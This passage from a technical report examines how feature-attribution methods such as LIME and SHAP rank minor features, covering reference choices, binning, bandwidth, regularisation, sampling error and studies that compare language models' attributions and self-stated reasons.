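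On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP's feature agreement is 0.140, below the random baseline's 0.197. Noise alone would lower agreement only to chance. A likely reason, as in the savings example, is that a feature such as debt ratio has a few extreme values, so after scaling it can have a large coefficient while most people's values are close to zero.

Integrated Gradients shows this most clearly. It averages the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the input being explained, then normally multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. Agarwal and colleagues switched off the multiplication, and the method scored 1.000 on HELOC. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zeros, it would have ranked a logistic regression's features exactly as Gradient × Input does and scored 0.205.

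LIME's high score also depends on its settings. Agarwal and colleagues turned off the default binning and drew 1,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution around each input, so LIME's coefficients approximated the local slopes. With the default bins, each coefficient measures the difference between the applicant's own bin and the others, so the coefficients are closer to contributions and would probably agree less with the regression's weights.

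### Contributions as the reference

One possible fix is to use contributions on both sides of the comparison. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) tried this on 20 tabular datasets, using the log odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. For a logistic regression, the log odds are a constant plus one term per feature, the feature's weight multiplied by its value. These terms were the reference. LIME and SHAP were also set to explain the log odds instead of the probability, so both sides referred to the same output.

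They repeated the test with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. Its log odds are also a sum, and each feature's term compares how likely that feature's value is in the two classes. They also included a third method, local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output.

The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the reference for three ways of scaling the features. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, min-max scaling maps each feature to the range 0 to 1, and robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range.

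| Model and scaling | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standardised | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression, min-max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression, robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes, standardised | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes, min-max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes, robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

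For logistic regression, LIME beats SHAP with standardised features but does much worse with either of the other scalings. Scaling hardly affected the models' predictive performance. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues do not explain why scaling changes the order of the methods, or why it does so for only one type of model.

The reference itself is a likely explanation. Multiplying a weight by a feature's value gives the feature's contribution relative to zero, and what zero represents depends on the scaling. Zero represents the average person after standardising, but someone with the lowest value on every feature after min-max scaling. Changing the scaling therefore changes the reference ranking, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In naive Bayes, shifting or stretching a feature affects both classes equally and cancels out when they are compared, so the reference stays the same.

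They describe the log odds terms as the only decomposition the model uses. This is true of the model's arithmetic, but choosing a different zero point would change the terms but not the predictions.

Their smallest example has this ambiguity. They trained a logistic regression on two yes/no features, and it gave both a weight of 0.422. For an input where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the terms (weight times feature value) are 0.422 and 0, so only the first feature counts. Against a background of all four possible inputs, the Shapley values are +0.211 and −0.211, so the features tie for first place by absolute value.

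When the log odds are linear, a feature's local permutation importance is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average and actual values. Apart from the sign, this is exactly the feature's Shapley value against the training data. The two methods should therefore give the same ranking, so it is puzzling that with standardised features one averages 0.550 and the other 0.396.

Both should also match the reference perfectly on standardised numeric features, whose average is zero. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues didn't standardise the yes/no columns for categories, which could account for part of the shortfall. The rest must come from how they ran the methods, such as the choice of background rows or the number of features SHAP kept. They were surprised that local permutation importance did best and had no good explanation for it. Because of this discrepancy, the averages are weak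 evidence about how well LIME or SHAP orders features in general.

The results also vary widely between datasets. With logistic regression and standardised features, LIME's average ranged from 0.048 to 0.811 and SHAP's from −0.301 to 0.898.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that many unimportant features can lower the correlation, because their order varies at random. They discount this because at least one method usually averages above 0.4 on each dataset. But a six-feature ranking with the first feature right and the rest in random order averages 0.43, so an average above 0.4 doesn't rule out the problem.

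### What known weights can establish

Comparing the surrogate with known weights is a useful first check. If a method can't recover the quantity it estimates on a linear model, it is unlikely to do so on a neural network. Success on a linear model is much weaker evidence about how the method will do on a neural network, because minor features are harder to separate once a model has curves and interactions.

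The check also can't be run on the models people most need explained. A neural network has no list of weights that gives each feature's importance, so Agarwal and colleagues could compute agreement only for their logistic regressions. They scored their neural networks by how far the predictions moved when they perturbed features.

Some researchers get around this by generating synthetic labels from a rule with known weights, training a complex model on them and using the rule as the reference. Agarwal and colleagues describe the flaw in this method. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with them. A model can be accurate using only C and D. A correct explanation of that model would name C and D, but the benchmark would score it as wrong.

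Their own generator avoids this by making all the features independent within well-separated clusters, each with its own weights. They offer a proof that the most accurate possible model would then follow the rule in every cluster, but a trained model may not be that accurate. Their logistic regression can't follow the rule because it has one set of weights for ten clusters, so they sensibly used its fitted coefficients as the reference.

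### The same method applied to both models

A researcher without known weights can run the same attribution method on the complex model and the surrogate, then compare the two rankings. This works when the surrogate is a complete model, such as a small decision tree that imitates the complex model across the whole dataset. A single local linear fit has no predictions outside the neighborhood it was fitted to for the method to explain.

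The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) calls comparing the surrogate's feature ranking with the complex model's a test of internal fidelity, and traces the usual measure to Messalas and colleagues (2019). Their top-j similarity is feature agreement with j in place of k, averaged over many inputs. Both rankings come from SHAP values, and the complex model's ranking is the reference.

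The test can detect when two models give similar outputs but rely on different features, which accuracy can't show. For example, salary and income tax rise together, so a complex model might use salary while the surrogate tree uses tax. Their outputs would be nearly the same for almost everyone, but salary would rank first in the complex model and tax would rank first in the tree. Amparore and colleagues (2021) use counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that flip the prediction, to look for the same problem. If the two models need similar changes, their decision boundaries are probably similar.

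Using the same method for both models also removes the mismatch between sensitivity and contribution, but the two rankings then share the method's faults. If SHAP's background is a poor choice, it is equally poor for both models, and their rankings can agree closely while misrepresenting both. High top-j similarity is evidence that the two models behave alike under SHAP, but not that SHAP's ranking is right for either of them.

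### Open language models as stand-ins

The same question arises with language models. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text and perhaps a few probabilities, so researchers often study an open model and hope the findings also apply to closed ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The open models are surrogates in a looser sense than LIME's, because nobody fitted them to the closed models' outputs.

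Most of the results come from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. Chlenski and colleagues ran 3,270 of them. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and took the change in the log odds of "True" against "False" as that sentence's attribution. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the squared Pearson correlation, for both the predictions and the attributions. Across all 55 pairs, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions.

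Most of the gap between agreement in predictions and agreement in attributions comes from mixing questions whose answer is True with questions whose answer is False, so the gap is weak evidence that the models reach the same answers for different reasons. When the questions are mixed, two models that merely pick the right side on most of them will have highly correlated predictions. Among questions whose answer is True, the medians are 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose answer is False, they are 0.407 and 0.429. When both models also answer correctly, attributions agree much better than predictions, at 0.559 against 0.214 for True and 0.508 against 0.197 for False.

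Chlenski and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o. For this pair, they also measured top-one agreement, which is how often the same sentence of the passage had the largest attribution in both models. They sorted the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same top sentence 82% of the time, and r² was 0.57. In the other two thirds, the figures were 47% and 0.14.

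Qwen's 82% agreement with GPT-4o is higher than that of two simple baselines. On those prompts, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Counting shared words is therefore enough to achieve most of Qwen's agreement.

Top-one agreement and correlation can also move in opposite directions. When Chlenski and colleagues sorted the prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer, the most confident third had a higher r² than the rest (0.52 against 0.43) but a slightly lower rate of matching top sentences (57% against 61%). These figures are medians over six models, including GPT-4o, that they accessed through a hosted service. A model can be very confident even when no single sentence determines its answer.

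Minor sentences also add noise to the ranking. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 between their attributions but a Spearman correlation of only 0.869. Chlenski and colleagues explain this by the many attributions close to zero, whose order changes from run to run. A surrogate can't reliably reproduce an order that changes between runs of the reference model. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, which produces many more small attributions, the median r² between models fell from 0.451 to 0.168.

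An auditor would probably care most about a hosted model's mistakes, where Qwen is less useful as a stand-in. When Qwen made the same mistake as a hosted model, the two shared a top sentence on 66–80% of the prompts in Qwen's top third. When the hosted model was wrong but Qwen was right, they shared one on only 40–49%. The auditor would need to know that Qwen had made the same mistake before trusting its explanation of the failure.

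This kind of reference shows whether two models respond to the same deletions, but deletion can miss evidence that a model relies on. If a passage states the key fact twice, removing either sentence may change nothing, so both get attributions near zero in each model. The models then agree, although their rankings leave out the evidence that mattered. The test also requires access to probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families.

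### A model's own statement

A language model can also name the factor that mattered most. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared such statements with a fitted linear surrogate. They asked models to choose between two options, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high, and to name the single most important attribute. For a choice between drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

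Each combination of model setting and theme (drugs, policy or software) had its own logistic regression, fitted to 4,800 choices from 400 problems, with four prompt versions per problem and three samples per version. The inputs were the differences between the two options on each attribute.

An attribute's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by that difference. The fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most to the surrogate's predicted choice. Unlike LIME, this approach uses a single surrogate for all problems in a theme, but the contributions still vary from problem to problem.

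On new problems, the surrogate predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time, but the surrogate's driver matched the attribute the model named only 61.0% of the time. These averages cover four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with reasoning on and off. Freedman and Toni also asked the models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the surrogate's driver 61.3% of the time.

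A random pick from four attributes would match 25% of the time, but that baseline is too low because a model can rule out any attribute that favours the option it rejected. A perfect score was impossible because two responses to the same test problem named the same attribute only 62.4% of the time. If the fitted driver is the same for all twelve responses to a problem, it can match at most about 81% of them. Inconsistency between responses therefore explains some of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

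The stated attribute differed from the fitted driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the two largest contributions, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gap. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni used the driver of the choice the model actually made, not of the predicted one. Many of the mismatches are therefore near ties, in which calling one attribute the most important means little.

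When the surrogate and the statement disagree, either could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tested 314 such cases by changing the problem and asking the model again. Removing the information about the fitted driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing that about the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the choice changed in 59.6% of cases for the fitted driver and 30.6% for the stated attribute.

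This result favours the surrogate, at least in the three settings tested. But a surrogate should do well on this kind of test, since it was fitted to predict how choices respond to differences in the attributes. The stated attribute still changed the choice about a third of the time, so it was often a real influence even when it wasn't the largest.

A model's statement is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a surrogate is correct. It is better suited to the reverse question of whether people can rely on the model's statements about its own decisions. It also gives no information about minor features when the prompt asks for a single attribute instead of a full ranking, so a surrogate could match every statement and still put the other three attributes in the wrong order.

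## How a dominant feature hides weaker ones when the surrogate is fitted

A feature can rank near the bottom of an explanation for two reasons. The model may not use it for inputs like the one being explained, in which case the low rank is correct. Or the model may use it, but the surrogate misses its effect because, once a dominant feature is included, adding others barely improves the fit. In both cases, the explanation gives the feature a small coefficient or none.

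### When a low rank is correct

Suppose the lender's model rejects everyone in the lowest quarter of incomes and uses debt only to score the rest. For an applicant well below the cut-off, changing only her debt does not change the result. Debt should therefore rank last in her explanation, even if it is the second most important feature for most other people.

LIME would rank debt too high for this applicant. The artificial applicants it generates have incomes from all four bins, and with six features and the default bandwidth, those outside her income bin carry 72% of the total weight. Debt does affect their scores, so its coefficient is 72% of what it would be without the income rule.

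*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) claims that local surrogates can hide locally influential features in favour of globally influential ones. It illustrates the difference with a decision tree, where a feature near the root affects predictions almost everywhere, while one that appears only near the leaves affects a small region.

The simplest way to tell a correct low rank from a lost effect is to test the model without the surrogate. An analyst can keep the applicant's other values fixed, vary her debt across its range and run the model at each value. If the output never changes, the low rank is right. The check takes only a few dozen runs, but it misses features that matter only when another feature changes too.

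### How little the fit gains from a minor feature

In this example, a linear model has four independent features, each with a variance of 1. The weights are 10 for A, 1 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D. These weights are invented, and the results below were calculated from them for this report, not taken from published research.

When the features are independent, each adds its squared weight to the variance of the output. A adds 100, B adds 1, C adds 0.64 and D adds 0.36, for a total of 102. A therefore accounts for 98% of the variance, although its weight is only ten times B's.

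R² hardly changes when a surrogate gets the other three features wrong:

| Surrogate coefficients (A, B, C, D) | What is wrong | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | Nothing | 1.000 |
| 10, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | Minor features in reverse order | 0.997 |
| 9, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | A is 10% too small | 0.990 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | Minor features missing | 0.980 |
| 10, −1, −0.8, −0.6 | Minor features all have the wrong sign | 0.922 |

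A surrogate that puts the minor features in exactly the wrong order has a higher R² than one that ranks every feature correctly but underestimates A by a tenth. Most analysts would accept any R² in this table.

Squared error alone doesn't hide a feature, however. With no penalty, no limit on the number of features and plenty of samples, least squares returns all four weights exactly, because even a 0.4% improvement in the fit reduces the error. The minor features can still be hidden because anything else that affects the fit, such as a penalty, a depth limit or random error in the coefficients, can easily outweigh 2% of the variance.

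Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) report a result in *S-LIME* that fits this pattern. They explained a logistic regression on a diabetes dataset and compared each explanation with the features the regression used. LIME's surrogates had an average R² of 0.99 but recovered only 88% of those features on average. If each explanation listed four features, as in the paper's R² results, missing one on half of the inputs would give about 88%.

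A low R² is a more useful warning. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, simulated data from four real features and added eight noise features. He trained a boosted-tree model on it and explained three predictions with a version of LIME that uses a lasso penalty:

- At an R² of 0.72, the four real features outweighed all the noise features.
- At 0.57, one noise feature had a fairly large contribution.
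- At 0.40, that noise feature ranked first.

Hall notes that the boosted model may have fitted the underlying rule badly. If the model had learned to use the noise feature, the surrogate would be partly correct to rank that feature highly.

### Penalties and limits on the number of features

A lasso penalty makes a surrogate shorter by charging for the absolute size of its coefficients. The fit minimises

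½ × (mean squared error) + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients)

When the features are independent and have unit variance, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ and sets any that would cross zero to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. With λ at 0.7, the coefficients are 9.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

A loses 7% of its weight, B loses 70% and D falls to zero. A was ten times as large as B and is now 31 times as large, so reading the coefficients as proportions would seriously underestimate B. The R² is still 0.982. Removing A would take a λ of 10, so a penalty that is small relative to the dominant feature can remove the others.

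With independent features, the lasso subtracts the same amount from every weight, so it deletes minor features but doesn't reorder them. Deleting only D doesn't lower the agreement score, because D belongs in last place anyway. The score starts to fall when C is deleted too. At a λ of 0.9, both weights are zero, and the surrogate no longer shows which feature matters more. If the software breaks the tie at random, feature agreement at k = 3 averages 0.83.

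When features are independent and have equal variance, LIME's default ridge penalty divides every weight by the same number. The ratios between the weights therefore stay the same, and the penalty doesn't shrink any weight to zero.

LIME can also limit the number of features directly. Ribeiro and colleagues do this with K-Lasso, which selects K features with the lasso and then refits them by ordinary least squares. With K set to 2 in the example, the lasso selects A and B, and least squares restores their exact weights of 10 and 1. The surrogate has no coefficients for C and D. Kernel SHAP's default limit of ten features similarly leaves features out when a table has many columns.

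A limit of K features keeps or drops a feature according to its rank, not how much weaker it is than the top feature. If K is 10 and the model has only four features, all four are kept however dominant A is. The agreement curve can be perfect up to K and then drop towards the chance level, because the features beyond K are tied at zero.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes several ways to get a ranking from a sparse surrogate. One multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. Another starts with a penalty λ high enough to remove every feature, lowers it gradually and ranks the features by the order in which they appear. In the example, A appears when λ falls to 10, B at 1, C at 0.8 and D at 0.6. This order ranks all four features correctly, whereas the coefficients of a surrogate fitted at a λ of 0.9 leave C and D tied at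 zero.

### How correlation reorders the minor features

When features are correlated, a penalty can reorder them as well as remove them. The table shows the lasso coefficients at the same λ of 0.7 when one minor feature is correlated with A.

| Feature | Weight | All independent | A and D correlated at 0.5 | A and B correlated at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.30 | 9.53 | 8.80 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
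| C | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The penalty makes A's coefficient too small, so part of A's effect is left unexplained. When D rises and falls with A, it can account for some of that leftover effect, so D's coefficient stays above zero and D ranks above C. When B tends to fall as A rises, the leftover effect lowers B's coefficient, and the surrogate drops B and keeps C even though B is the most important minor feature.

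Ridge regression can distort the ranking of minor features more than the lasso here. With A and D correlated at 0.5 and a penalty equal to a tenth of each feature's variance, the coefficients are 8.89 for A, 0.91 for B, 0.73 for C and 1.05 for D. A is still first by a wide margin, but the penalty has moved less than 5% of its weight onto D, which is enough to raise D from last place to second and push B and C down one place each.

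These results occur only with both a penalty and correlated features. Without a penalty, least squares would recover the four weights exactly in every column, as long as no feature is a perfect copy of another.

LIME's default settings for tabular data avoid the problem almost completely. LIME samples each feature separately, which removes any correlation between features, and its default weight is a product of one factor per feature, so weighting the samples doesn't bring the correlation back. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, the ridge penalty would also have to be about 500 to match the example, and the default is 1.

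Other versions of LIME are more exposed to this problem because the features in their samples are correlated. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, by Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, describes DLIME in its review of earlier work. DLIME clusters the training data and builds its samples from the nearest cluster, so they keep the correlations in the real data. The text version of LIME introduces correlations because it first draws a random number of words to delete from each copy of the document. When it deletes many words from a copy, every word is more likely to be missing from that copy. In a long document, this gives any two words a correlation of about one third before weighting.

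*bLIMEy* (2019) recommends a linear surrogate for measuring feature importance only if the features share the same range and are "reasonably" independent. *LIMEtree* (2020) adds that interactions between features can also harm a linear explanation. Independence and a lack of interactions are both hard to achieve with realistic samples. Sampling each feature separately makes the features independent, but it includes combinations that may never occur, such as an applicant with a very low income and enormous savings.

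Correlation in the training data can also give a feature a high rank for a reason that has nothing to do with the surrogate. A suppressor variable has no relationship with the outcome, but it helps a model remove noise from another feature. If a bathroom scale records a person's weight plus that of their clothes, the weight of the clothes helps correct the reading even if it doesn't predict the person's health. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give suppressors non-zero importance. This is a false positive for someone studying what causes the outcome, but it is correct for someone studying the model, because the model does use the variable.

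### Trees as surrogates

Some analysts use a small decision tree instead of a linear surrogate. According to Hall, people reading such a tree take the features that appear often and near the top to be the important ones.

A regression tree picks each split to remove as much variance as possible. If all four features in the example are uniformly distributed, splitting one at its median leaves half its range on each side. Variance is proportional to the square of the range, so the split removes three quarters of that feature's variance. The table compares how much variance the best split on A and the best split on any other feature would remove at each level.

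| Level | Gain from A | Best gain from another feature | Feature the tree uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.00 | 0.75 (B) | A |
| 2 | 18.75 | 0.75 (B) | A |
| 3 | 4.69 | 0.75 (B) | A |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.75 (B) | A |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.75 (B) | B |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.48 (C) | C |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.27 (D) | A |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.27 (D) | D |

A tree of depth four has 16 leaves and splits only on A. Its R² is 0.977, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal that three features are missing. B, C and D are tied at zero. If the software breaks the tie at random, feature agreement at k = 2 averages 0.67, which is the chance level for a ranking of four features that has the first one right.

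The tree finds the minor features in the correct order if it grows deep enough. But D doesn't appear until the eighth level, where the tree has 256 leaves and is too large to read as an explanation. A linear surrogate shows the same order with only four coefficients. The tree uses its early splits to approximate a straight line in A with steps, and until the fifth level, each further split on A reduces the error more than a first split on B would.

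A surrogate tree does better when no feature dominates. Hall fitted one to his boosted-tree model, and it prominently displayed all four real features and possible interactions between them. He warns that a shallow tree gives only a rough picture of the model, and recommends always checking the tree's error. When one feature dominates, the error can be low even though the ranking is incomplete.

Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene tested trees as local surrogates inside LIME, using four classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. Decision-tree surrogates reached an R² of about 1.0 under several sampling methods, whereas ridge regression fell as low as 0.047. This is a strong result for a nonlinear surrogate's fit, although they explained only three test inputs. They also measured how consistent the ten highest-ranked features were between runs but had no reference importances,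 so we can't tell from their results whether the trees ranked the minor features correctly.

### How bins change the coefficients

LIME's default settings for tables have no correlation and almost no penalty, but they can still reorder minor features, because the surrogate uses bins instead of the original values. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg work out what this does to a linear model. With many samples and no feature selection, each coefficient is

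weight × (average sampled value in the input's own bin − average of the other bins' averages)

The multiplier in brackets depends on the bin and can differ between features, so the coefficients don't always rank features in order of their weights.

With a variance of 1, each of the four uniform features from earlier runs from −1.73 to 1.73, and the boundaries between its four bins are at −0.87, 0 and 0.87. The absolute value of the multiplier is 0.58 in the two inner bins and 1.73 in the two outer ones. The table applies these multipliers to one input.

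| Feature | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Multiplier | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.58 | 5.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 1.04 |

The weights rank the features A, B, C, D, and so do the contributions, measured here against an average of zero. LIME ranks them A, D, B, C. The choice of reference can't explain the disagreement, because both references give the same order. Sampling error can't explain it either, because LIME's ranking here is based on the values it approaches as the number of samples grows.

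D moves up to second place because its value is just over a bin boundary. If its value were 0.85 instead of 0.90, its coefficient would drop from 1.04 to 0.35 and the whole ranking would be correct. As Garreau and von Luxburg point out, LIME gives the same explanation to any two inputs that share all their bins, apart from sampling noise. Two very similar inputs on either side of a boundary can get quite different explanations.

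Feature A ranks first in any bin because the largest multiplier is only three times the smallest, too little to overcome A's tenfold lead. That threefold range can easily reorder features whose weights are 20% or 25% apart. Top-one agreement can therefore be perfect on a model like this even when much of the order below A depends on the bins rather than the weights.

The multiplier is sometimes zero, which removes even a dominant feature from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a linear model of ten uniformly distributed features. With four bins, LIME gives the features clear non-zero coefficients. With five, an input with central values falls in the middle bin of every feature, the bins on either side cancel out, and all ten coefficients are close to zero. They consider this a flaw, since changing the number of bins shouldn't erase a meaningful feature.

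The default of four bins prevents this for features with a symmetric distribution, because none of the four is in the middle, but it can still happen with skewed features. Suppose the sampled incomes average $20,000, $40,000, $70,000 and $150,000 in the four bins. Together, the other three bins also average $70,000, so anyone in the third bin gets an income coefficient of zero, however heavily the lender's linear model depends on income.

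Binning also makes R² hard to interpret, because a single yes/no variable can't reproduce a straight line. If every sample has equal weight, the surrogate for the four-feature model has an R² of 0.56 when all the values are in outer bins and 0.06 when they are all in inner bins. The coefficients are proportional to the model's weights in both cases, so the ranking is perfect. A surrogate that used the original values and included only A would have an R² of 0.98 but would give no information about the order of the other three features.

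### How bandwidth changes the coefficients

In *Explaining the Explainer*, their first study of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that the choice of bandwidth, which controls how fast the sample weights fall off, can remove an important feature from the explanation. They analysed a slightly different version of LIME, which measures the exact distance between each sample and the input instead of counting mismatched bins. They also assumed a linear model and normally distributed training data.

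The test model was 10 × (first feature) − 10 × (second feature), with eight other features that had no effect. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients of about zero. It gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their weights in the model are equal in size. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient was zero, while the first feature's was not.

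The reason is again a matter of balance. A small bandwidth concentrates the weight around a point between the input and the average of the training data. If that point is exactly in the middle of the input's bin, the samples above and below the bin cancel out and the coefficient is zero. For a feature with mean μ and variance σ², an input value x and a bin with midpoint m, this happens when

bandwidth² = σ² × (x − m) / (m − μ)

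The critical bandwidth exists only if the right-hand side is positive, which requires the value and the mean to be on opposite sides of the midpoint. For a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the third bin runs from 0 to 0.67. A value of 0.43 in that bin gives a critical bandwidth of 0.52, close to the one in their experiment.

The model's weight doesn't appear in the formula, so a dominant feature can vanish as easily as a minor one. But an analyst is unlikely to choose exactly the critical bandwidth by accident, so the uneven multipliers at ordinary bandwidths are probably the more common problem for minor features. At a bandwidth of 1, the multipliers were 1.14 and 0.41. If B had the smaller multiplier and D the larger, B's coefficient would be 0.41 and D's would be 0.68, reversing their order. A's coefficient would be at least 4.1, so A would still rank first.

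This switch-off doesn't happen in LIME's default version. In their later analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg show that with the default weights, the bandwidth has no effect on the coefficients for a linear model. They suggest the difference comes mainly from the earlier study's use of the same mean and spread for every bin, but the weights seem a more direct cause. By default, all samples outside a feature's bin get the same reduction in weight for that feature, however far away they are. Changing the bandwidth changes that reduction equally for all of them, so their average stays the same.

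The formula for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, simplifies in the same way. With the default bins, many samples and no penalty, the bandwidth therefore affects the ranking only if the model has interactions.

Suppose a model with four binned features adds 10 points when A is in the same bin as in the input being explained, 1 point when B is, and 1.5 points when C and D both are. Moving C out of its bin lowers the output by 1.5 points, and moving B lowers it by only 1, so C and D should rank above B. At the default bandwidth, which is 1.5 for four features, LIME gives B a coefficient of 1 but C and D only 0.44 each, because D is already outside its bin in most of the samples and C has no effect on those. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the coefficients of C and D rise to 1.07, which puts them above B. A's coefficient is 10 at both bandwidths.

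A smaller bandwidth gives the better answer here, but it makes the coefficients less reliable because the fit depends on few samples. Only about 20 of 5,000 samples match the input on all four bins, and a sample with two mismatches has a weight of just 0.02 at a bandwidth of 0.5. If the bandwidth gets close to zero, all the coefficients shrink to zero.

Gaudel and colleagues observed both effects on a random forest trained to classify wines, with LIME's bins turned off. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight was on the input itself. At bandwidths of 0.75 and 100, LIME returned usable explanations of the same prediction, but the two explanations ranked the features in different orders. For the two inputs whose fit they plotted, the surrogate never explained more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output, so no bandwidth produced an obviously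 correct ranking.

Changing the bandwidth can also reverse the sign of a feature's coefficient. This happened to one of the four features Garreau and von Luxburg plotted when they varied the bandwidth for a nonlinear model trained on wine data. They recommend a large bandwidth, which avoids the region where coefficients vanish or behave erratically, and they consider LIME's default satisfactory. A large bandwidth produces steadier coefficients, but as the interaction example shows, these coefficients describe the model's average behaviour over a wide area more than its behaviour near the input.

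Gaudel and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by changing the sampling. LIME draws its samples first and weights them afterwards, so a small bandwidth gives most of them almost no weight. Their method, S-LIME, draws all its samples close to the input and weights them equally. As the bandwidth shrinks, its coefficients approach the model's slopes at the input. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, S-LIME recovered all the features the model used and LIME recovered 52%, when each method used the bandwidth that gave it the best R².

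The method doesn't help with models made of flat steps, such as decision trees and random forests. Their slopes are zero almost everywhere, so at small bandwidths S-LIME's coefficients are zero too. A bandwidth that works for one input also may not work for another. For a deep neural network that classifies time series, R² peaked at a bandwidth of 0.0001 for one input, 0.003 for a second and 0.02 for a third.

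## How random sampling reorders features of similar weight

LIME's binning can put minor features in the wrong order even with unlimited samples. In practice, LIME draws a few thousand new samples each time, so its coefficients also vary from run to run. Kernel SHAP has the same problem. A feature's rank is stable only if the gap between its weight and the next feature's is large compared with the sampling error, and minor features often have nearly equal weights.

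### The chance that two features swap places

The model with weights of 10 for A, 1 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D shows how large the risk can be. The features are again independent and uniformly distributed with a variance of 1, and the results are calculated from the invented weights.

If the model is exactly linear, every run recovers the same four weights. The coefficients vary between runs only if the surrogate leaves residuals (differences between the model's outputs and its own).

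Suppose the model's output jumps from −10 to +10 as A passes its average, instead of rising in a straight line. This might happen in a lender's model with an income cut-off. A still contributes a variance of 100. The best straight line through the jump has a slope of 8.66 and leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 5.

Each minor feature's coefficient then has a sampling error, meaning its standard deviation across runs, of about

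residual standard deviation / √n

where n is the number of samples. With 500 samples this is 5/√500, or 0.22. The order of B and C depends on the difference between their coefficients. Their errors are independent, so the error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.32. The true difference is only 0.20. With this many samples the difference approximately follows a normal distribution, which gives

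probability of a swap = Φ(−gap × √n / (√2 × residual standard deviation))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For 500 samples this is Φ(−0.63), or 26%. For 5,000 it is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

| Samples | Error of the difference | B and C swap | Two runs disagree on B and C | B, C and D all in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.32 | 26% | 39% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 10% | 18% | 79% |
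| 5,000 | 0.10 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Two runs disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the true order, because a mistake in either run is enough to make them differ. Comparing runs with each other will therefore show more reordering than comparing single runs with a reliable reference.

A's lead over B is 7.66, about 24 times the error with 500 samples, so top-one agreement is 100%. But all the noise that reorders the other features comes from A. If A's jump went from −1 to +1 instead, the residual standard deviation would be 0.5, and 500 samples would almost never swap B and C. How hard it is to rank B and C therefore depends on how well a straight line fits A, even when the weights of B and C stay the same.

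The calculation assumes equally weighted samples, no penalty and independent features. Correlation between B and C makes them harder to separate. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a swap with 5,000 samples rises from 2.3% to 7.9%.

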